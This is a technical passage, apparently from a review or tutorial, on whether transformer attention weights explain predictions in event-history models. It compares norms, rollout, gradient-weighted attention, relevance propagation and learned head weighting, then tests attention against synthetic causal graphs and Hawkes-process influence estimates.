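Here $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, and $f(x_j)$ is its value vector multiplied by the head's output matrix. This method is called norm-based analysis. In the four-event example, the eye test is the current position, and the last two columns show what happens if the value vectors have lengths of 0.1, 2, 1 and 1.

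| Event | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia diagnosis | 0.61 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| White blood cell count | 0.22 | 2 | 0.45 |
| Flu vaccination | 0.08 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Eye test | 0.08 | 1 | 0.08 |

The blood count contributes about seven times as much as the pneumonia diagnosis, although its weight is little more than a third as large.

Trained models contain similar mismatches. Kobayashi and colleagues examined BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words, on 992 Wikipedia passages. Its heads give large weights to commas, full stops and the marker that separates two passages, but the corresponding vectors tend to be short. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for the separator, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. BERT also gives common words shorter vectors than rare ones, a pattern that does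 not appear in the weights.

Kobayashi and colleagues also used a German-to-English translation model to match each English word to its German source. In the best layer, alignments based on norms had an error rate of 25.0%, compared with 29.8% for those based on weights. Because people made the reference alignments, this result shows that norms give more plausible alignments, but not necessarily ones more faithful to the model's computation.

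The main weakness of norms is that they don't measure direction. Two contributions with equally large norms cancel out if they point in opposite directions. A long vector may also point in a direction that has no effect on the rest of the network.

### The residual connection

The residual connection can substantially change the other events' share of the total. Without it, the contributions from the other three events have a combined length of 0.59 if they all point the same way. The eye test contributes 0.08 through attention, so the other events supply $0.59 / (0.59 + 0.08)$, or about 0.88 of the total. Adding a residual vector of length 3 in the same direction as the eye test's own contribution raises the eye test's part to 3.08 and lowers the other events' share to 0.16.

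Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, call this share the mixing ratio. For position $i$, with a sum over all heads $h$, it is

$$r_i = \frac{\left\|\sum_{j \neq i}\sum_h a^h_{ij} f^h(x_j)\right\|}{\left\|\sum_{j \neq i}\sum_h a^h_{ij} f^h(x_j)\right\| + \left\|\sum_h a^h_{ii} f^h(x_i) + x_i\right\|}$$

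The formula adds the vectors before measuring their length, so contributions that point in different directions partly cancel. If the three other events in the example contributed at right angles to one another, the ratio would be 0.13 instead of 0.16. The full version also rescales the vector in every term, a step called layer normalisation.

Judged by attention weights alone, 97% of what a position in BERT receives comes from other positions. The figure falls to 85% when measured using norms, to 22% when the residual connection is also included, and to 19% when layer normalisation is included as well. For RoBERTa, a related model, the final figure is 16%. A heat map of BERT's attention weights therefore shows a minor part of what each layer does.

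These averages may not carry over to other models. Most words in BERT's input are unhidden and BERT only has to reproduce them, which favors preserving each position's vector. A model that predicts the next event has to produce something new at every position, so developers of medical models and recommenders need to measure the ratio themselves. The ratio also varies within BERT, from 1% to 61% across individual positions, and hidden words draw more on their context in the middle and later layers.

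Even when the ratio is low in each layer, the layers together can still mix the inputs heavily. If every layer of a 12-layer model kept 81% of a position's own content, and these shares simply multiplied, only about 8% of the original would remain at the end. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, compares this mixing to stirring paints until they become one colour. The residual connection slows the mixing by adding each position's own vector back after every round.

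### Attention sinks

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 studies of attention sinks, positions that draw heavy attention but carry little information. In Llama and other common language models, the first token receives the most attention in 98% of heads. In BERT the sinks are usually markers and punctuation, and in image models they are often patches of plain background.

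#### Recognising a sink

One rule in the survey adds up the attention that a position receives from all $L$ positions and compares it with the average:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{L} a_{ij} > \tau \cdot \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} a_{ik}$$

The survey gives $\tau = 1{,}000$ as an example threshold, but under this rule a history with fewer than 1,000 events can never contain a sink. The attention weights from each position add up to 1, so in a history of $L$ events the average on the right is exactly 1 and no position can receive more than $L$. The average medical record has 1,364 events, so a sink there would need 73% of all the attention.

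*What are you sinking?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2025) uses a rule that works at any sequence length. It typically counts a position as a sink if at least 30% to 50% of positions give it a weight in the top tenth of all weights. Both rules measure only attention, so an analyst still has to check that the position carries little information, for example by looking at its value norms or erasing it.

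Causal masking, which prevents each position from attending to later ones, also inflates the totals for early events. If every position in the four-event example spread its attention equally over the events available to it, the pneumonia diagnosis would receive a total of $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 \approx 2.08$ and the eye test only 0.25. Analysts should compare a suspected sink with this baseline, or count only the attention from later positions.

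#### Why sinks form

Softmax makes each head's attention weights sum to 1, even when nothing in the history is relevant to that head. Su and colleagues describe a widely discussed explanation, in which the head puts the surplus weight on a position where it will not disrupt the output. If that position has a short value vector, the head adds almost nothing to the result. Under causal masking, the first position is the natural place for the surplus because it is the only one that every position can attend to. BERT has no such mask and still has attention sinks, so masking influences where they form but is not necessary for them.

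This explanation fits the short vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues found for the separator. Another explanation is that sinks limit over-mixing, because a head that attends to a sink mixes in less information from other positions. The two are compatible, since the first describes what a head does in a single layer and the second describes why that helps over many layers.

Ruscio and colleagues propose instead that sinks are reference points that give the model a stable coordinate system. They distinguish models with one dominant sink, such as Llama, from models with several weaker ones, such as Qwen 2.5, and from models like BERT that use both ends of the text. These distinctions are useful, but part of the explanation is weak. They argue that rotary encoding, which marks positions by rotating queries and keys, favors the first token because its vectors stay unrotated. But under rotary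 encoding, position affects a score only through the distance between two positions, so being unrotated gives the first token no advantage in itself. Sinks also form in models without position encoding.

#### The GPT-2 circuit

In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) traced how the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 produces its attention sink. They ran the model on 300 passages of ordinary text, mathematics and code, each 40 tokens long. In layers 4 to 11, positions in the second half of a passage gave an average of 56% of their attention to the first token.

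GPT-2 adds a learned constant vector $b$, the query bias, to each query. A score therefore has a part that depends on the query and a part that does not:

$$(q_i + b)\cdot k_j = q_i\cdot k_j + b\cdot k_j$$

The second part is the same for every position $i$. It is unusually large for the first token because the first layer's feed-forward network turns the code for "position 1" into a vector with three very large entries. The key matrices then turn this vector into keys that line up with the query bias. As a result, nearly every later position gives the first token a high score, whatever the text is about.

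Ran-Milo and colleagues tested each step by changing it and measuring how much of the sink remained.

| Change | Share of the original sink that remained |
|---|---|
| Set the query bias to zero | 45% |
| Give the first token the code for position 2 | 3% |
| Swap the processed position signals of tokens 1 and 2 | 6% |
| Swap their raw position codes at the same point | 99% |
| Zero the parts of the key matrices that read the three large entries | 65% |
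| Zero three other parts, chosen at random | 100% |
| Erase the identity of the first token | 99.7% |

The last row matters most for anyone reading a heat map. The attention sink remained when the first token lost its meaning, so the heavy attention did not depend on what the token was. In a patient's history, the first event may be a birth record or a childhood vaccination, and a reader could easily explain a large weight on it in medical terms that have no basis in the model.

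Other models have sinks even though they lack a query bias, feed-forward networks or position encodings, so their sinks must arise in other ways. Ran-Milo and colleagues explain how the sink arises but not what it is for.

A common response is to delete the sink from the map and rescale the other weights, but this can also mislead. Suppose a head gives 0.98 to the sink, 0.015 to a diagnosis and 0.005 to a blood test. After rescaling, the diagnosis has a weight of 0.75 and appears to dominate, although the head contributed almost nothing. Norms avoid this problem because they keep the original scale.

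### Attention rollout

Norms describe one layer at a time, and in later layers the vectors they measure are already mixtures. Attention rollout tries to trace these mixtures back to the original inputs. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the heads in each layer $l$ to get a single matrix $A_l$, mix it equally with the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection, and multiply the layers together:

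$$\hat{A}_l = \tfrac{1}{2}A_l + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R = \hat{A}_L \hat{A}_{L-1}\cdots\hat{A}_1$$

The product adds up the contributions of every path from an input to a position. If the last layer gives a weight of 0.3 to a position that got half its content from the pneumonia diagnosis, that path adds 0.15 to the diagnosis's estimated contribution.

Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural. They measured the rank correlation between the attention each word received and the effect of blanking it out. For the raw weights, the average correlation fell from 0.69 in the first layer to 0.10 in the second and −0.11 in the third. For rollout, it rose with depth and reached 0.71 in the last layer. A related method, attention flow, treats the weights as capacities of pipes and computes the largest possible flow from each input.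 Its correlation reached about 0.70 by the third layer, but its running time grows with the fourth power of the sequence length.

The methods were not as successful on larger models. In a pretrained sentiment classifier, neither method's correlation with gradients exceeded 0.14. Rollout leaves out the value vectors and assumes that half of every layer's output comes from the residual connection. After one layer of the four-event example, rollout gives the other events a share of 0.46, compared with 0.16 in the calculation with norms. It gives the pneumonia diagnosis a share of 0.31, but the diagnosis's actual share is below 0.02.

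Causal masking causes a worse distortion. The first event can attend only to itself, so any share it receives during the multiplication stays there. With equal attention over all visible events, rollout through 12 layers would assign about 92% of the eye test's content to the pneumonia diagnosis, only because it came first. Abnar and Zuidema tested only models without a mask, and warn that models with one need a correction for how many positions each token can see.

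Repeated multiplication also erases differences between positions. In *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) measure this with the Dobrushin coefficient $\kappa$, which is half the largest total absolute difference between any two rows of $R$. For $d$ inputs, they show that every row lies within $2\kappa(d-1)/d$ of the average row, so all positions have nearly the same map when $\kappa$ is small. In transformers that predict a person's age from metabolic measurements, $\kappa$ shrank with depth. Rollout in a deep model may therefore reveal little about which event drew on which other event, even if it still ranks the inputs overall. Its overall ranking also agreed only weakly with an approximation to SHAP, which scores inputs by their effect on the output. Biccari and colleagues accordingly use rollout to diagnose how attention spreads, not to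 explain predictions.

Finally, rollout gives the same map whichever class scores highest (*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, 2026). A model that predicts both pneumonia and diabetes from one position would have a single rollout map for both predictions.

### Gradient-weighted attention

To explain a particular prediction, one can multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, do this for every head, set negative products to zero, and average over the $H$ heads. For the output $y$, such as the score for pneumonia, each layer gives

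$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_h \left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^h}\odot A^h\right)^{+}, \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the plus sign marks the step that removes negative numbers. $R$ starts as the identity matrix because each position initially contains only itself. After the last layer, the row of $R$ for the position used for the prediction gives each input's score.

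Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, give the reasoning behind the product. If the output were a linear function of the attention weights, multiplying each weight by its gradient would give exactly the amount it adds. The gradient also brings in the value vector. If $g_i$ is the sensitivity of $y$ to the head's output at position $i$, then

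$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_{ij}} = g_i \cdot f(x_j)$$

A value vector gives a small gradient if it is short, or if it is long but points in a direction that does not affect the output, so the method corrects the main weakness of norms. It also discounts heads that do not affect the prediction, whereas rollout counts all heads equally. Serrano and Smith found that ranking inputs by weight times gradient was often the best of their methods for recurrent classifiers, which supports the approach.

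But the output is not linear in the weights, and the gradient describes only small changes. If a patient's predicted risk has levelled off because several events all point to the same disease, each event may have a gradient near zero. Discarding negative products can also hide events that lower a prediction. For example, a vaccination that lowers the predicted risk of flu may be missing from the map for flu. A doctor might want to see that event most of all, so an analyst should compute the negative part separately.

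### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output score and works backwards. At each layer it divides the score of each unit among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what they supplied:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}} R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is what unit $i$ supplied to unit $j$, and in practice a small constant keeps the denominator away from zero. If a unit with relevance 10 received 3 from one input and 2 from another, the inputs get relevance 6 and 4. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the final scores of the inputs add up to the output.

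Attention complicates this procedure because it multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the input. A version called CP-LRP treats the weights as constants and sends all relevance through the values. AttnLRP splits the relevance equally between the weights and the values, then passes the weights' share back through the softmax to the queries and keys.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves that the equal split violates implementation invariance, a basic axiom requiring that two networks that compute the same function have the same explanation. For example, suppose $y = x_1x_2x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, which gives an output of 24. A network that computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$ assigns 12 to $x_3$ and 12 to the product $x_1x_2$, so the three inputs score 6, 6 and 12. A network that computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$ scores them 12, 6 and 6, so the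 highest score moves from $x_3$ to $x_1$ even though the function is the same.

You and your colleagues confirmed the problem in two image classifiers with simplified attention. The classifiers had the same weights and differed only in the order of multiplication, but their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of 0.79 instead of 1. Neither set of scores agreed with leave-one-out (correlations of 0.07 and −0.07). Standard attention puts a softmax between the multiplications, so the same direct test is impossible, and the practical size of the problem in ordinary transformers is unknown.

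They then compared several methods on BERT models that classify reviews. One method, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. In the table, "separation" compares removing the lowest-ranked words first with removing the highest-ranked first, and a higher separation is better.

| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, single sentences | Correlation with leave-one-out, film reviews | Separation, single sentences | Separation, film reviews |
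|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

You and colleagues conclude from the higher correlation for CP-LRP that passing relevance through the softmax is a major source of error. The evidence is good on single sentences but slight on film reviews. The separation scores also give reason to doubt leave-one-out as a standard. On film reviews, both forms of relevance propagation separated important from unimportant words about twice as well as leave-one-out did, probably because long reviews repeat themselves, so removing any one word changes little. Low agreement with leave-one-out is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it seems. Rollout does poorly on both correlation and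 separation.

Event histories may need one more correction, because the time of an event can matter as much as its type. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) identifies positional attribution, the relevance that belongs to a token's position, as the component missing from relevance propagation for transformers.

### Learning which heads to trust

All of these methods combine the heads by a fixed rule. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) presents AT2, which instead uses experiments to find which heads predict the effect of removing an input. In an example from the paper, a language model answers a question about a kicker's shortest field goal. One head concentrates on the three distances in the article, while two others attend to apparently unrelated words, so averaging all three heads would obscure the useful one.

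AT2 gives each head $h$ in layer $l$ a coefficient $\theta_{lh}$, and the score of an input $s$ is a weighted sum of the attention it receives:

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{l,h}\theta_{lh}\,\text{Attn}_{lh}(s)$$

Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted the coefficients using 2,000 examples. For each example, they hid a random half of the inputs 32 times and recorded how the probability of the model's original response changed. They then chose the coefficients whose scores best predicted these changes. Fitting takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but scoring a new example afterwards takes less than half the time of a single run.

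In tests on three language models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, AT2 predicted the effect of removing words and sentences better than average attention or gradients did. It performed about as well as fitting a separate model to many removals for each example, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. In a question-answering task with many distractors, deleting the passages with the lowest scores improved the model's answers.

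These results are strong evidence that attention weights, once calibrated, contain information about what a model uses. But Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained and tested AT2 with the same method of removing inputs, and a different method might give different scores. AT2 also adds up separate scores, so it cannot represent two events that matter only together. Each attention head has one coefficient for all examples, even if the head is useful for some patients and not for others.

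A more flexible model could lift some of these limits. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) trains ExpNet, a small neural network that turns attention patterns into importance scores, and tests it across tasks. The training target of any such network determines what its scores mean. They estimate what the model uses if the network learns from the effects of removing inputs, but what people find plausible if it learns from words that people have highlighted.

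### Choosing a method

For a few short histories, removing events directly, singly and in groups, is better than using the approximations. Removing each event in turn from a history of 40 events takes 40 runs, which is little compute for a small model. At 1,364 events per patient, fitting AT2 takes 64,000 runs, about as many as single removals for 47 patients, so AT2 makes sense for explaining thousands of predictions. Delphi-2M would need only one coefficient for each of its 144 heads, but a developer would have to fit them on medical histories, since the tests so far involve text.

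Norms are the right tool for studying what a particular head does, along with the mixing ratio, which shows whether attention matters much at that position. They need only one run and access to the model's internal vectors. Gradient-weighted attention or CP-LRP is better suited to explaining why a model predicted one disease and not another, because both start from the chosen output. CP-LRP also keeps negative scores, which helps when some events lower the risk, but it is harder to apply to a new design because every type of layer needs its own rule.

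Rollout is the weakest choice for most event models, which are deep and use causal masks. Anyone who uses it should run it again with equal attention weights and report only the difference between the two maps.

Analysts should run the erasure tests on a sample of predictions whichever method they pick, using two kinds of removal and random sets of events for comparison. If two methods rank different events first, removing each event separately and then both together is usually a faster way to decide between the rankings than debating the formulas.

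## Checking attention against sequences with known causes

Hospital records and purchase histories rarely show which event caused which, so researchers usually cannot check a model's attention heat map against the true causes. Synthetic data make this check possible. A researcher chooses a graph that fixes the direct causes of each event (its parents), generates sequences from the graph, trains a model to predict them, and compares the model's attention with the graph. A match shows that training can produce attention weights that reflect causes, though training on real records may not. A mismatch in such a simple setting is a strong warning that attention may not reflect causes in real records either.

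### A small example

*How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) presents a test of this kind and a theory of why it works. In one of the paper's graphs, position 1 is the parent of positions 2 and 3, position 2 is the parent of 4, and position 3 is the parent of 5. Position 6 has no parent and is the parent of the event the model must predict.

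A simple version needs only two event types, A and B. Before generating each sequence, toss a coin to choose a rule. Under the "repeat" rule, each event has a 90% chance of being the same type as its parent. Under the "switch" rule, it has a 90% chance of being the other type. Events without a parent are A or B with equal probability. The graph is the same for every sequence, but the model sees neither the graph nor the coin. One sequence might look like this:

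| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | none | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | none | 6 |
| Event | A | B | B | A | A | B | ? |

The next event's parent is a B, so the model should attend to earlier events whose parents were also Bs. These are at positions 4 and 5, and both are A, so the next event is probably A. A model that wrongly treated each event as the child of the one just before it would attend to positions 3 and 4 instead. Those hold one B and one A, which gives no reason to predict one over the other.

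Nichani and colleagues ran a larger version with 20 positions and three event types. Each position had a 50% chance of having no parent, and otherwise its parent was a random earlier position. Every sequence had its own transition probabilities, the chances that each type of parent produces each type of child. The model had two layers with one head each. After training on each of 20 random graphs, the average first-layer weight from an event to its parent was 0.837. Equal attention to all visible positions would give about 0.14.

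### How training finds the parents

The trained model solves the task in two steps. In the first layer, each event attends to its parent and stores a copy of it, so position 4 holds "A, with parent B". In the second layer, the last event attends to every position where the stored parent has the same type as the last event, and the model averages the events at those positions.

Even this ideal solution produces a misleading heat map in its second layer. Position 6 causes the next event, but the second-layer attention from position 6 goes to positions 4 and 5, which only serve as examples of what a B leads to. Only the first-layer weights match the graph.

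Training finds the parents because of a property of the gradient. Early in training, apart from an error that shrinks as sequences get longer, gradient descent raises event $i$'s attention score for position $j$ most where the following quantity is largest:

$$g_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{s,s'} \frac{\pi(s'\mid s)}{\mu(s')}\,P(s_j = s,\; s_i = s')\right] - 1$$

Here $\pi(s'\mid s)$ is the probability that a parent of type $s$ has a child of type $s'$, $\mu(s')$ is the overall frequency of type $s'$, and the average runs over the possible rules. If $j$ is the parent of $i$, the joint probability is $\mu(s)\pi(s'\mid s)$, and the formula becomes

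$$g_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{s,s'} \frac{\mu(s)\,\pi(s'\mid s)^2}{\mu(s')}\right] - 1$$

This is the $\chi^2$ mutual information between parent and child, a measure of how far the two are from being independent.

The two-type example makes the calculation easy. Let $\rho$ be 0.8 under the repeat rule and −0.8 under the switch rule. For two positions separated by $d$ links in the graph, $g$ is the average of $\rho^{d+1}$ over the two rules. Position 5 then has these values:

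| Earlier position | Links from position 5 | $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (the parent) | 1 | 0.64 |
| 1 (the grandparent) | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |

The grandparent scores zero because it usually matches position 5 under both rules (switching twice restores the original type), so it cannot help the model tell the rules apart. Position 2 does help, but less than the parent. The parent's score therefore grows fastest and keeps growing until the parent receives nearly all the attention.

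The general proof uses the data processing inequality, the result that passing information through an intermediate step cannot add to it. Any other earlier event is connected to the child only through the child's parent, so it cannot carry more information about the child than the parent does.

The theorem assumes that each event has at most one parent, always at the same position, that no transition is nearly impossible, that parents have a real influence on their children, and that the sequences are long. The proof covers a simplified model, with most of its parameters fixed at the values seen in trained models and the two layers trained one after the other. The rules must also vary enough across sequences to average out to no preference. If every sequence followed the repeat rule, the formula would give position 5 a value of 0.8 for attending to itself, more than the 0.64 for attending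 to its parent.

If events have several parents, a model can use one attention head for each, so any single head shows only one of an event's causes. Nichani and colleagues found that models trained on sequences with two or three parents per event do this, but they have no proof that training always produces this arrangement.

For real data, the most important assumption is that the parent appears in the sequence. If an unrecorded event causes the events at positions 3 and 5, the event at position 3 may carry more information about the one at position 5 than any other recorded event. The model would then attend to position 3, although changing the event there would not affect position 5.

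### When the structure changes between sequences

A fixed graph is unrealistic for most event histories, where the cause of an event may be one step back in one history and three steps back in another. D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Selective Induction Heads*, kept the transition probabilities fixed and instead varied the distance between an event and its cause. For each sequence, they drew $k$ at random from a set such as 1, 2 and 3, and made every event depend on the event $k$ steps earlier. The model has to infer $k$ from the sequence.

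The best possible predictor uses Bayesian model averaging. It makes one prediction for each value of $k$ and weights it by the probability of that value given the sequence so far:

$$P(x_{T+1}\mid x_{1:T}) = \sum_k w_k\,P(x_{T+1}\mid x_{1:T}, k), \qquad w_k = \frac{P(x_{1:T}\mid k)}{\sum_m P(x_{1:T}\mid m)}$$

D'Angelo and colleagues show how a three-layer transformer can come close to this. In the first layer, each event attends to its candidate parents in proportion to the probability of a transition from each parent to that event. If these probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the events one, two and three steps back, those are also the attention weights. The second layer collects these weights from the whole history. The third layer attends to the event at the distance with the highest average weight and copies it, and the model predicts what usually follows that event. The mechanism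 is called a "selective induction head" because it first selects the distance, whereas an ordinary induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current event and copies what came after it.

The transformer averages the weights, whereas Bayesian model averaging multiplies probabilities. A single impossible transition therefore rules out a distance in the Bayesian method but only lowers its average in the transformer. D'Angelo and colleagues prove that the true distance has the highest expected average in special cases, such as when there are only two candidate distances. They rely on simulations for other cases.

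Trained models predicted about as well as a method that picks the most likely distance. Their attention maps in the first and third layers were nearly identical to the theoretical ones, while the second-layer maps differed somewhat. When the second layer had only one head, trained models outperformed the researchers' own one-head design, but their solution was hard to interpret. A model can therefore find the right structure without a readable map in every layer. The informative layer also differs from the earlier fixed-graph task, where the last layer attended to examples. Here the last layer attends to the cause of the next event.

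Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structures In-Context*, went further and drew a new graph for every input. Each input contains several example sequences from the same graph, followed by a new sequence to predict. They prove that a two-layer transformer can carry out Bayesian model averaging on this task. The first layer collects the events at the same position in each example. The second layer's attention from position $h$ to a candidate parent $h'$ is then

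$$a_{hh'} = \frac{\prod_l \pi(x^l_h \mid x^l_{h'})}{\sum_{h''}\prod_l \pi(x^l_h \mid x^l_{h''})}$$

where $l$ runs over the examples. Suppose events repeat their parent's type 90% of the time, and there are three examples and two candidate parents. The first candidate matches the event in all three examples, which has probability $0.9^3 = 0.729$. The second matches in two, which has probability $0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.081$. The attention weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and these are exactly the probabilities that each candidate is the parent.

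This is the clearest case of an attention weight with a causal meaning. Trained models came close to the theoretical solution, both in how well they picked parents and in their learned parameters. Standard transformers with feed-forward networks learned the same attention patterns. But the weights are correct probabilities only if one of the candidates is the parent. They always add up to 1, so if the true parent is missing from the record, the other events share all the attention.

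The result also weakens when events are continuous measurements, such as laboratory values, instead of types. The ideal calculation then includes a squared term for each candidate, which the attention scores in this design cannot represent. Trained models were noticeably worse than the ideal method at picking parents when they had few examples, but about as good with close to 20.

### Granger causality and intervention

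These experiments treat time as a series of numbered steps. Models of irregular event histories usually predict an intensity $\lambda_k(t)$, the expected rate of events of type $k$ at time $t$ given the history so far. Research on such models mostly uses Granger causality, which concerns only forecasts, in place of causation proper. Let $\mathcal{H}(t)$ be the full history before time $t$, and $\mathcal{H}_{-j}(t)$ the same history without events of type $j$. Type $j$ does not Granger-cause type $k$ if

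$$\lambda_k(t \mid \mathcal{H}(t)) = \lambda_k(t \mid \mathcal{H}_{-j}(t)) \quad \text{for all } t$$

Causation under intervention asks instead what would happen to type $k$ if someone prevented or produced events of type $j$.

One event can Granger-cause another without affecting it if both have a common cause that the record omits. Suppose 10% of patients have an unrecorded infection. Infected patients have an 80% chance of a cough and later a 30% chance of pneumonia. For other patients the chances are 10% and 1%, and coughing does not affect the risk of pneumonia in either group. Pneumonia then follows in 14.6% of patients with a cough and 1.7% of those without, so cough Granger-causes pneumonia. But if a medicine stopped every cough, the overall pneumonia rate would stay at 3.9%. If the record included the infection, cough would not improve the forecast and so would no longer Granger-cause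 pneumonia.

A real cause can also fail to count as a Granger cause. Suppose a drug damages the kidneys and the damage causes anaemia. If the record includes the kidney damage, knowing about the drug may not improve the forecast of anaemia, even though withholding the drug would prevent the anaemia.

### Three ways to extract influence from event models

Most of this work builds on the Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each past event temporarily raises the rate of future ones:

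$$\lambda_k(t) = \mu_k + \sum_{i:\,t_i<t} \alpha_{k,k_i}\,\phi(t-t_i)$$

Here $\mu_k$ is a background rate, $\alpha_{k,k_i}$ is how strongly the past event's type $k_i$ influences type $k$, and $\phi$ describes how that influence fades. Type $j$ Granger-causes type $k$ exactly when $\alpha_{k,j}$ is above zero. The model is easy to interpret, but it cannot represent events that suppress others or events that have an effect only in combination. Neural versions can be more flexible, and researchers have tried three ways of recovering the influences from them.

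#### Reading the attention weights

Zhang, Lipani and colleagues (2019), in *Self-Attentive Hawkes Process*, replaced the sum over past events with self-attention. Their model, SAHP, includes the time of each event in its position code, so irregular gaps affect the attention scores. To find out which event types influence which, they averaged the attention weights for each pair of types. On badges awarded to users of the question-and-answer site StackOverflow, most types attended to earlier events of the same type, which the researchers attribute to attention measuring similarity. They relate the large weights between different types to how often those types occur together, which, like similarity, does not require one type to influence another.

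They also had synthetic data with known influences, but used them to check only the predicted rates, not the attention weights. Those data would have been a weak test of the weights anyway, because both event types influenced themselves and each other, so there was no case without an influence to compare against.

#### Building the meaning into the model

The second approach is to design the model so that its parameters have a Granger interpretation. Wu, Idé and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Granger Causality from Instance-wise Self-attentive Hawkes Processes*, kept the sum of the Hawkes process but let a neural network set the strength of each individual event's influence. In their model, ISAHP, the influence of past event $j$ is

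$$\alpha_j = \log\left(1 + e^{\,a_j\, w\cdot v_j}\right)$$

where $a_j$ is the attention weight, $v_j$ the value vector and $w$ a learned vector. Wu and colleagues interpret $\alpha_j = 0$ as meaning that event $j$ has no Granger influence.

The quantity to read is therefore $\alpha_j$, which can differ sharply from the attention weight. By this formula, an event with an attention weight of zero still has an influence of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The influence falls below $\log 2$ only if $w\cdot v_j$ is negative, in which case more attention means less influence.

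The Granger interpretation is also looser than Wu and colleagues suggest. The model's background rate also depends on the history, through an attention-weighted sum of all past events, so an event with a negligible $\alpha_j$ can still change the forecast. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and argue that penalties during training largely resolve it. But an event can also affect the forecast through the softmax, because each event changes the attention weights of all the others.

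#### Attributing predictions after training

The third approach analyses a model's predictions without changing the model. Zhang, Panum and colleagues (2020), in *CAUSE*, trained a recurrent network without attention, then compared its forecast for each history with its forecast for the same history with the event types blanked out. Integrated gradients divide the difference among the past events. The influence of type $j$ on type $k$ is the total contribution of all $j$ events to the predicted number of $k$ events, divided by the number of $j$ events. This value can be negative, so CAUSE can detect suppression. Because the blanked history keeps the event times, CAUSE attributes none of the difference to timing.

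#### Results on known graphs

The CAUSE and ISAHP studies both scored several methods by AUROC, which here is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen true influence above a randomly chosen absent one. The Synergy data are synthetic and have five event types, two of which jointly trigger a third. MemeTracker records when phrases appeared on different websites, and its "true" graph is an approximation based on which sites link to which. RPPN is a recurrent model with an attention layer.

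| Method | Source of the influence score | Synergy, ISAHP study | MemeTracker, ISAHP study | Synergy, CAUSE study | MemeTracker, CAUSE study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Hawkes process | Fitted strengths | 0.885 | 0.616 | 0.872 | 0.404 |
| RPPN | Attention weights | 0.827 | 0.437 | 0.891 | 0.492 |
| SAHP | Attention weights | 0.182 | 0.832 | – | – |
| CAUSE | Attribution after training | 0.761 | 0.739 | 0.991 | 0.623 |
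| ISAHP | Built-in strengths | 0.967 | 0.835 | – | – |

SAHP's attention weights did almost as well as the best method on MemeTracker but far worse than chance on Synergy, where they ranked an absent influence above a true one 82% of the time. Reversing that ranking would have recovered information about the Synergy graph, but nobody could have known to reverse it without already having the graph. RPPN did well on Synergy and poorly on MemeTracker. Attention weights sometimes track influence in these models, but the user has no way to tell when.

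The comparison between CAUSE and ISAHP is less clear. On Synergy, CAUSE scored 0.991 in its own study, which is higher than ISAHP's score, and 0.761 when Wu and colleagues ran it. Synergy has only 25 pairs of types, so a few misplaced pairs change the score considerably. The two studies also use MemeTracker data from different periods.

Two further synthetic datasets in the CAUSE study help explain why attention fails. In one, events only suppressed one another, and CAUSE scored 0.921 while RPPN scored 0.448. Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot distinguish suppression from excitation. The other dataset came from an ordinary Hawkes process. A Hawkes model with a flexible time course scored 0.997 on it, ahead of CAUSE at 0.920 and RPPN at 0.595, so a simple model is the better choice if its assumptions hold.

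Wu and colleagues also tested whether the methods could detect a joint effect in individual histories. In Synergy, events of types 0 and 1 together trigger type 3 events. ISAHP gave a type 0 event 15% to 25% more influence on a later type 3 event when type 1 was also present. SAHP's attention changed by at most 2.5%.

### Attention as a structural equation model

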